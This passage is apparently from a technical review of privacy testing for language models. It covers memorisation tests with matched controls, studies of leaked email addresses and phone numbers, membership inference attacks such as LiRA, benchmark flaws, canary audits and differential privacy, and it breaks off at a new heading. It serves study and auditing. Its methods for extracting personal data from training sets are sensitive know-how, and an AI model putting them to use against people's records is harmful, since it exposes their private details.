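Suppose a tester has 999 controls and a target false-positive rate of 1%. If nine controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the tester claims memorisation. If ten do, p is 1.1% and the tester makes no claim. The cut-off is therefore the tenth-highest control score, which the candidate must exceed. With N controls and a target rate α, the cut-off is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

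The guarantee holds because a non-member of the same kind as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking of scores, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,000. This is true for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make false claims rarer.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, p can never fall below 0.1%, so a tester who set a target of 0.05% could never get a positive result. The guarantee on the false-positive rate holds only on average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate is above target for roughly 44% of possible sets, although it is no more than 0.18% for 95% of all possible sets.

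The guarantee also applies to only one claim at a time. A tester who applied the 0.1% threshold to 5,000 non-members would expect about five false claims. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, the tester would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim across 5,000 candidates to 0.1%.

### Short and long passages

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received a 50-token prefix and continued it by greedy sampling.

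With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the members. The same test flagged 1.84% of non-members, which is the false-positive floor. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 24% of the apparent extractions may be false. All the candidates were in the training data, so "false" means that the match could be explained by the text being predictable. The calculation does not identify which matches are false.

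With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the members, but the share of controls it reproduced fell to 0.04%. Even that figure is too high, because the only control it reproduced turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

Probabilities show the effect of length more clearly than greedy answers. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because many unseen suffixes of that length are also nearly certain. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of about one in 110,000 was enough. Although short suffixes produce more matches, the researchers estimated that 2.64% of the long ones were memorised, compared with 1.06% of the short ones, after subtracting the false-positive rate.

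### Memorised but out of reach

To measure how much of a single book a model has memorised, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took four books from Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a control book that the same author published after the training cutoff. The control for *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, removed quotations of older text from the control, and used the highest remaining control score, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for memorisation. This threshold is based on the maximum observed in one book and does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

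For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Probabilities this small are normal for 50 tokens of unfamiliar prose. If each token has a probability of 0.3, the whole passage has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is therefore far more likely than the model's general knowledge of English would explain, even though it is still too unlikely to ever appear in the model's output.

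By this standard, the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). When the researchers required scores 100,000 times higher than each book's threshold, the shares fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

Extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues chose a limit of 100,000 attempts as an illustration. Within that limit, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7% when they allowed differences of up to five tokens.

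They therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. Passages near the one-in-nine-million cut-off that Satvaty and colleagues used would not qualify with that many attempts. The larger figure for *The Da Vinci Code* is relevant to a dispute over what the weights contain, and the smaller figure is relevant to a dispute over what a user could obtain.

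### Failed tests and poor controls

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. The model may still have memorised others. A different prompt might extract passages that a 50-token prefix does not, and a memorised passage can be so predictable that its score looks ordinary. The test limits false positives but does not measure how many memorised passages it misses.

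*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that researchers studying memorisation more commonly tolerate false negatives than false positives. This caution suits a court deciding whether a model copied a novel, but is less suitable for a privacy audit, because a person whose phone number the test misses may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

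Poor controls can distort the result in either direction. If the candidates are formulaic legal notices and the controls are literary prose, the controls will score too low, and the tester will mistake predictable wording for memorisation. The guaranteed false-positive rate then no longer applies to the candidates. If some controls contain training text, the threshold rises and the tester misses real memorisation. Removing the 12 of 5,000 Wikipedia controls that had this problem raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

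A recently published text may still be an invalid control, because it can contain older text that the model trained on. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The same problem affects studies that conclude extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text they never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that two such studies did not remove near-copies of training text from their supposedly unseen material. Some texts, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, can have no close control because their author is dead and can't write new ones. A tester can still compare the stories with other mysteries, but this supports a weaker claim.

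### Are leaks of personal data memorised?

Guessing is a particular problem with personal data, which is often short and follows regular patterns. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the leaks found by earlier tests of this kind were guesses. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public collection of web text. They tested three models trained on mC4, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters.

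Their framework, called cue-resistant memorisation, counts a recovery only if the prompt did not already give most of the answer away. They measure the overlap between a prompt p and a target s as

c(s, p) = length of the longest string that s and p share / length of s,

after converting both to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two according to their lengths.

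If the prompt is "name: Jane Smith, email:" and the target is janesmith@gmail.com, all nine letters of "janesmith" appear in the prompt, so the first part has an overlap of 1. The word "email" shares four of the five letters of "gmail", so the second part has an overlap of 0.8. The weighted average is (9 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 14, or 0.93.

In one test, the models received the 100 tokens that preceded each address or number in the training data. The largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for recovered addresses and 0.50 for the rest, and 0.85 for recovered phone numbers and 0.18 for the rest. For many of the recovered phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero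 in every language.

In another test, the prompt gave the person's name and sometimes one other detail. The largest model recovered 172 email addresses across all versions of the prompt, and 143 of them were Gmail addresses. Only three had also appeared in the first test. If the model had memorised these addresses, one would expect it to produce more of them when given the original context.

The overlap filter is crude because it would also discard a memorised address such as janesmith@smallfirm.com, where the name makes up half the address but nothing in the prompt suggests the employer. A comparison with 16,826 records whose email addresses did not appear in the training data provides stronger evidence. At each level of overlap, the largest model recovered seen and unseen details at almost the same rate. This test is similar to the matched comparison, and its result makes it unlikely that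 memorisation produced most of the hits.

A few cases do look like memorisation. The largest model completed a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. Completions like these can expose someone's personal details even when the averages are near zero.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. They counted 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers in the largest model's output. They consider this negligible because real details made up less than 0.3% of what the model generated and many were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". But they did not estimate how many invented phone numbers would match a real one by chance, so the phone number count is hard to interpret.

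### How far the result generalises

None of the three models had more than 13 billion parameters, and model size affects memorisation. In the Hubble experiments, larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions. In the Wikipedia tests by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, the estimated memorisation rate at a 10% false-positive target rose from 15.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 23.2% for one with 32 billion. At the stricter 0.1% target, however, the rate was about 3.7% for both the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. A reinforcement-learning experiment, described in a later section, found genuine recall in larger models.

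Luo and colleagues also used a mild attack. They generated one 15-token answer per prompt with greedy decoding, which misses details that would appear with repeated random sampling. They did not sort the records by how often each occurred in the training data either, although more copies meant more memorisation in Hubble.

The results were less clear-cut for a different model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It completed 333 addresses from the Enron emails. Their average overlap was 0.77, against 0.55 for the addresses it missed, a much smaller gap than in the main study. When the prompt gave only a name, GPT-J recovered 28 addresses, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail. The other half are harder to explain as guesses of a popular provider, although their overlap was also high. Luo and colleagues make a good case that earlier tests exaggerated how much personal data models of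 this size leak, but their results do not set an upper limit on leakage for larger models or more persistent attackers.

### Prompts in another language

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, reach a more alarming conclusion. They took English web passages that led up to 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and used up to 200 tokens of each passage as a prompt. They then translated the prompts into French, Italian, Spanish and German and tested seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. These are the numbers of details recovered by two models of similar size, the mainly English GPT-J 6B and the multilingual Qwen2.5 7B:

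| Type of detail | GPT-J, English | GPT-J, French | Qwen2.5, English | Qwen2.5, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles | 1,020 | 426 | 591 | 479 |
| Email addresses | 726 | 121 | 328 | 210 |
| Phone numbers | 495 | 18 | 285 | 54 |

A search for 200 translated passages of each type found no exact copies online, so the models had probably not trained on the translations. Rewording the English prompts without translating them cut recovery of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of the original level. Nazare and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the details in English and can retrieve them through representations shared across the languages.

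The experiment does not rule out guessing, because it has no unseen passages as controls and no measure of overlap. A faithful translation preserves names, and a name is often enough to suggest a Twitter handle or an email address. A multilingual model would also be better than GPT-J at using clues in a French passage, so its higher scores in French could come from either memorisation or guessing. Rewording may have weakened recall of a stored passage, removed useful clues, or both. The developers of the Llama and Qwen models have not confirmed that they trained on these passages, and Nazare and colleagues infer that they probably did from the success of the attack itself.

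Phone numbers are the best evidence for memorisation here, since a number can't be guessed from its owner's name. GPT-J's recoveries fell from 495 to 18 after translation, as expected if recall depended on the exact English wording. The few numbers still recovered need checking, though, because the model could have inferred them from a similar number elsewhere in the passage, which translation would leave unchanged. Testing the same models on passages published after their training, with the same mix of names and nearby numbers, would show how many recoveries require memorisation.

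## Membership inference: testing whether a record was in the training data

A model can expose a person without reproducing any of their record. If a hospital trains a model only on the patients in its HIV registry, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) notes this risk for any disease-specific model. Membership in a web-scale training set reveals much less about a person, but it can still matter to a novelist who suspects copying or an auditor checking whether a company removed a record.

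Membership inference is also a general test for leakage. If members and non-members come from the same source and an attack separates them better than chance, the model must be leaking information about membership. Carlini and colleagues, whose membership game is described in the first section, call it the simplest and most widely deployed attack for auditing the privacy of training data. Unlike some extraction attacks, it works only on records the tester already has.

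### Three attacks, from cheap to expensive

The attack that needs the least compute is a loss threshold, which classifies a candidate record as a member if the model's loss on it is below a chosen value. Training lowers the loss on members, but predictable records have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. For example, a software licence that was not in the training data might have an average loss of 0.5 per token, while an unusual poem that was in the data might have an average loss of 3.0.

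Carlini and colleagues tried the loss threshold on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely to be members, only 48% were. The attack beat chance overall because it could reliably identify images with a high loss as non-members.

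A reference model corrects for how predictable the record is. The attacker runs the record through a second model that did not train on it and subtracts:

score(x) = loss of target model on x − loss of reference model on x.

If the reference model's loss is 3.4 on the poem and 0.5 on the licence, the poem scores −0.4 and the licence 0. A lower score suggests membership. A suitable reference model is hard to find. It should have been trained on the same kind of text but not on the same documents, and most developers collect whatever text they can find on the web, so their training sets overlap. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several reference models, and most performed poorly.

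Other attacks make a similar correction without a second model. One divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, and another compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a memorised text contains few tokens with very low probability.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, replaces the single reference model with many shadow models, which imitate the target.

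1. The attacker collects data from the same source as the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains the shadow models on random halves of this data, so that about half of them train on any given candidate.
3. For each candidate, the attacker records the loss of every shadow model and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the rest.
4. The attacker computes the target's loss on the candidate and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

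Λ = p(loss | candidate in training data) / p(loss | candidate not in training data).

Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the candidate in training and 2.6 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the target's loss is 2.1, Λ is e³, so this loss is about twenty times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For a licence with the same losses whether or not it was in training, Λ is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. In practice, Carlini and colleagues first rescale the model's confidence, because raw losses do not follow a bell curve closely. If the fitted curves are accurate, then by a standard theorem in statistics, no other test using the same measurement finds more members at a given false-positive rate.

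| Attack | What the attacker needs from or about the target | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The probability of each token in the record | None |
| Reference model | The same | One, trained on similar text |
| Likelihood ratio | The same, plus the model's design, its training method and data from the same source | Usually tens or hundreds, trained for the purpose |

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most experiments. This was feasible because a CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members, while the loss threshold found none. On a small GPT-2 model that had seen its training text 20 times, LiRA found 1.4% and the loss threshold found 0.1%. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) criticizes the amount of computation required even for smaller models.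 Few attackers could afford to train even one shadow model for a commercial language model.

### AUC and false accusations

Changing an attack's threshold changes its true-positive and false-positive rates. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives a curve, and many papers report only the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

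AUC gives every part of the curve the same weight, so more than half of a typical score comes from thresholds that no attacker would use because they flag most non-members. The hypothetical attack from the first section, which identifies one user in a thousand with certainty, has an AUC of about 0.51. The loss threshold on CIFAR-10 has a higher AUC even though it cannot confidently identify anyone.

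The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more informative, although, as the first section showed, most accusations can still be wrong when members are scarce. If a share π of the candidates are members, and the two rates are T and F, the share of accusations that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

If 1% of candidate records are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% is correct for only about 5% of the records it flags as members. On a benchmark where half the records are members, the same attack would be correct for 83% of the records it flags.

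*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found this drop in practice. When the share of members was realistic and models were trained to avoid overfitting, far fewer of the records LiRA flagged as members were correctly identified, down from nearly all. LiRA's scores still ranked records usefully, although the very top of the ranking changed from run to run. An auditor could use LiRA to choose which records to examine first, but one run is poor evidence that a company trained on a particular record or that a particular patient's data was in the training set.

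### Members and non-members from different dates

Early membership inference attacks on language models appeared more effective than they were. Developers seldom publish a set of unseen documents from the same source as their training data, so researchers assembled their own afterwards. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so an attack can score well by telling old text from new.

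In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that look only at the text and never query the model. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of members. Checking whether the latest date mentioned in a passage was before 2023 found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

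The blind classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets tested, including one of captioned images. For scientific papers, the classifier labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best reported attack identified 5.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template.

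When a blind classifier succeeds, the model may still leak, but the benchmark cannot distinguish a leak from a difference in the data. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) addressed this by testing attacks on members and non-members from the same source, and concluded that Min-K% Prob had been detecting the period a text came from. According to Maricato, the method's AUC falls from about 0.7 on WikiMIA to about 0.5 on matched Wikipedia text.

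### Fairer tests of pretrained models

Duan and colleagues used the Pile, a public collection of text officially split into training and test documents. They ran five attacks, including the loss threshold and a reference model, on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Except on code from GitHub, every AUC was below 0.6. The reference-model attack did best overall, with an AUC of 0.558 on a mixture of all sources for the largest model trained on deduplicated data.

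Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the attacks' poor performance. First, pretraining usually passes through an enormous dataset about once (one epoch), so each document leaves little trace in the model. In their tests on other models, the attacks improved with every extra epoch. Second, members and non-members are hard to tell apart because their text overlaps. In an average Wikipedia article outside the training set, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words of a real member, the attacks often classified it as a non-member, even though a model that outputs a lightly edited medical note has still leaked the note's contents.

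Weak attacks could also be the cause. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. After one epoch of training on an amount of data suited to each model's size, LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC ranged only from 0.547 to 0.699 even with nearly ideal conditions for the attacker.

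Training on the same data more than once made the models more vulnerable. Hayes and colleagues trained one model with 44 million parameters for one epoch on a full dataset, and another of the same size for two epochs on half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. For a model with 140 million parameters, it reached 0.797 after ten epochs. Bigger models were more vulnerable when the dataset stayed the same size, but not consistently when the data grew with the model, as it usually does in practice.

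The average also hid the fact that, for many records, a different random order of the training data was enough to change whether the attack classified them as members. Half the records in the pool were members, but even among the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 287 were not. If only 1% of the pool had been members, roughly 2.4% of records with such scores would have been members.

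The Pile's test set is also flawed, because researchers remove test documents that resemble training documents, which changes the kind of text in the test set but not in the training set. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these supposedly matched sets.

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that some developers save during training. If the developer shuffled the documents before training, those already used for training at a given checkpoint (members) come from the same distribution as those not yet used (non-members). For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first epoch, and took the non-members from the next 1,500 steps. For OLMo 7B, they used the checkpoint at step 400,000.

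The four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so they could not distinguish members from non-members using the text alone. The attacks hardly did better. Six of them scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and five scored between 0.490 and 0.521 on OLMo. None of the Pythia results differed significantly from chance. The best true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% was 2.5%, on the smallest model, and the same attack did worse on larger ones.

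These results do not rule out some leakage. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so an AUC below about 0.525 could not be distinguished from noise. The members came from all the training data up to the checkpoint, whereas Duan and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both found recently seen text easier to detect. Wang and colleagues did not have the compute to run LiRA, which needs many pretrained models. Wang and colleagues' own method also requires the exact order of the training data, which the developers of Llama and Qwen do not publish. Taken with the LiRA results, the benchmark suggests that pretraining leaves a faint trace of ordinary documents, which attacks that use little compute fail to detect.

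A weak membership signal can still be useful when many documents are tested together. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combine the scores of many paragraphs and documents, and argue that membership inference works on language models only in this way. Suppose that members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. Random variation hides this difference in a single document, but the average of 1,000 independent documents varies by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the difference becomes detectable. This can help a publisher find out whether a company trained on an archive, provided that the publisher has comparable documents that were not in the training data, but it does little for a patient with one record.

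### Fine-tuned models

Membership inference works much better after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small and often private dataset. The attacker can usually also obtain the public model that the developer started from, which makes an excellent reference model.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens reveal whether a text was in the training data. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B for three epochs on 10,000 educational texts and measured how much the loss on each token fell. The average fall was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for unseen texts of the same kind. The largest falls were useless for telling the two groups apart, because they occurred on common technical terms, which the model had learned to predict in both.

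The attack therefore slides short windows along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original, so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the result. Across eleven datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack, and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 5.2% to 14.6%. This is a serious leak for the people identified, but if 1% of candidates were members, only about 13% of the records flagged at that threshold would be members. The attack also needs the loss on every token, which an attacker can compute from downloaded weights but many commercial services do not supply.

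The Pop Quiz attack needs only the target model's answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 turn each record into four questions and classified the record as a member if the target model answered at least two correctly. They report an average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2.

That figure describes models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, on half of each of four datasets with between 864 and 10,000 records. The open models were trained on their half 100 times, or 200 times in one case. This much repetition makes the attack easier, and the result doesn't show whether the quiz would detect a page that appeared once in GPT-4o's pretraining data. The design avoids WikiMIA's main flaw, because members and non-members come from the same collections and all are newer than the models' original training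 data. Giving each model the same quiz before fine-tuning would show how many answers it could work out from the questions themselves or from general knowledge.

The rule of two right answers is also too lenient to support an accusation. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of four right about 26% of the time. If 1% of candidates were members and the quiz caught all of them, fewer than 4% of the candidates it flagged would be members. Requiring four right answers would cut the false positive rate under random guessing to 0.4%, but it would also miss more members.

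*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) argues that accuracy and AUC should no longer be the standard measures. It recommends reporting true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% or less, how well an attack's confidence matches its accuracy, and a comparison with simple baselines. The evidence from WikiMIA and from rare members supports these recommendations, although 1% is still a lenient limit when members are scarce.

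Their alternative benchmark is less convincing. It trains a classifier on five signals of leakage and averages its output over members and non-members. The classifier can learn to distinguish the two groups by date if their dates differ, and averaging over everyone again hides the few people who are most exposed.

### Do membership scores help extraction?

An attacker who extracts text from a model must decide which outputs are real training data, and could use a membership score to choose. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the training data. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and generated 20 candidates for the next 50, and a scoring method then picked one.

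With the best method of generating candidates, ranking them by the model's own probability picked the exact continuation for 50.7% of the passages. Most membership scores did about as well, a few did slightly better and two did consistently worse. An attacker gains little from using membership scores, probably because the model's probability already contains most of the same information.

A record with a high membership score can still be hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records LiRA ranked highest, 713 were true members, and the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A small drop in loss across a long document can reveal membership even when the model is unlikely to continue any part of the document exactly.

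A model can also reproduce training data when membership inference fails. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or phone number, gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before it and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, and did not produce it after an unrelated prefix. Yet on matched members and non-members, adding membership scores based on the same kind of sampling did not significantly improve a classifier that read only the text.

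Maricato attributes each of the 83 leaks, 64 of which were email addresses, to the particular document. The unrelated prefix rules out common strings, such as a company's general address, but ruling out guesses based on clues in the real prefix would require matched unseen documents, as in the previous section.

### Canaries

Auditors who control the training process can avoid the search for comparable non-members by making their own records. A canary is an artificial record with a secret that the auditor has chosen at random. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, used emails signed by invented people, each with a four-digit code. A typical audit goes like this:

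1. The auditor generates the canaries, with secrets that nobody could guess from the rest of the record.
2. The auditor adds them to the training data, varying how many times each one appears (its dose).
3. After training, the auditor gives the model the record without the secret and checks whether it produces the right code.
4. The auditor also computes the model's probability for every possible code and finds the rank r of the right one.

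The rank gives a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(r).

With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.3, when the correct code ranks first. A code in 100th place has an exposure of 6.6, and one in 5,000th place has an exposure of 1, which is about the median for a code that was not in the training data. Exposure can therefore be used to detect partial learning before the model can reproduce the code. It does not measure the probability of extraction, since even the top-ranked code may be improbable.

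The share of canaries that the model reproduces directly estimates leakage. If it reproduces 30 of 200 canaries that each appeared four times, the estimate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. Alternatively, the auditor can insert a random half of the canaries and measure how well an attack distinguishes them from the other half. Random selection removes any systematic difference in date or source between the halves, and the auditor can check the attack's false positive and false negative rates against the limit that differential privacy sets on them.

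All these estimates apply to canaries of one design under one training schedule. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that, in fine-tuning, the design can matter more than the number of repetitions. When the input email contained the code and the model had to repeat it in a rewritten version, the model learned to copy the code and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions. When the training input omitted the code, the model had to store it, and a few repetitions could be enough.

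A canary's exposure also varied with the other canaries in the run. When Qwen3 1.7B was trained on a mix of canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times, those that appeared twice had an exposure well above the baseline. When every canary appeared twice, exposure fell to the baseline. The two runs also differed in the total number of canary appearances, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, an auditor who had run only the second would have concluded that two repetitions were safe. Timing mattered too, as canaries that appeared a few times near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than those that appeared much more often near the beginning.

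Real records vary in all these respects. A customer's account number may appear both in the customer's message and in the reply, which encourages copying, or only in the reply, which encourages memorisation. It may also recur in several differently worded emails, while a typical canary repeats the same text. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and trying several plausible schedules and mixtures of canaries. An auditor still needs to know where secrets occur in the real data to judge which test most closely resembles it.

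## Differential privacy and unlearning: testing promises about retained data

A canary audit estimates leakage for one kind of artificial record under one training schedule. Differential privacy sets a limit on leakage for every possible record before training begins. Unlearning applies when someone wants to remove data that a model has already trained on.

### Epsilon, delta and the unit of protection

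Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so one dataset can lead to many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one entry in the dataset can change the probability of any result. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

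P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one entry, and any set S of possible results.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, one entry can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for results that exceed this limit.

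The developer chooses what counts as an entry. It can be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote, so a published epsilon means little unless the developer also states what an entry is.

### The limit on membership inference

The definition restricts every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Suppose an attacker has some rule for deciding whether Jane Smith's record was in the training data. Let S be the set of trained models that lead the attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the same probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

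TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Ignoring a tiny δ, ε = 2 limits an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate to a true-positive rate of at most 7.4%. If 1% of the candidates were members, at most about 7% of the candidates it identified as members would actually be members.

At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the first formula stops restricting the true-positive rate (TPR) once ε passes 4.6. With ε = 10, it gives a limit of about 22,000%. Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker answers "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ), but with ε = 10 this still allows a TPR of 99.996%.

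These are worst-case limits, and a real attack on a model with ε = 10 may do little better than chance. An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. If an attack on canaries identifies 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, the true epsilon is at least the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.0. Barring sampling error, that would disprove a developer's claim of ε = 2. A failed attack would not prove the claim, because a better attack might succeed.

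### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It modifies the ordinary training step, which computes the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the loss (the gradient) and moves the weights in that direction.

1. The software draws a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it to a maximum length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
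3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every component of the sum, in proportion to C.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy result and records the privacy loss of the step.

Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides influence up to that limit. Random batches also help, because an attacker cannot know which steps used a given record.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest accounting rule adds up the epsilons of all the steps. Under that rule, a total epsilon of 2 over 100,000 steps allows only 0.00002 per step, which would require an enormous amount of noise. Modern accounting software tracks the probability distribution of the privacy loss and includes the added privacy from choosing batches at random, so the same guarantee requires much less noise.

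The required noise does not grow with batch size, so it has less effect when the batch is large. Private training therefore works better with large batches, which take more compute.

### VaultGemma

Google released the best-known example in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as the company's earlier Gemma 2 27B. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

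The team called it the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. A year later, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used it as their example of private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

| Test (score, %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
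| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma paper puts the gap between privately and non-privately trained models at roughly five years of progress. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy explains only part of the difference between the two.

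The team ran a prefix attack on about a million training samples and found no exact copies or near-copies, which they defined as differing by up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorisation on the same test.

### Facts that appear in many records

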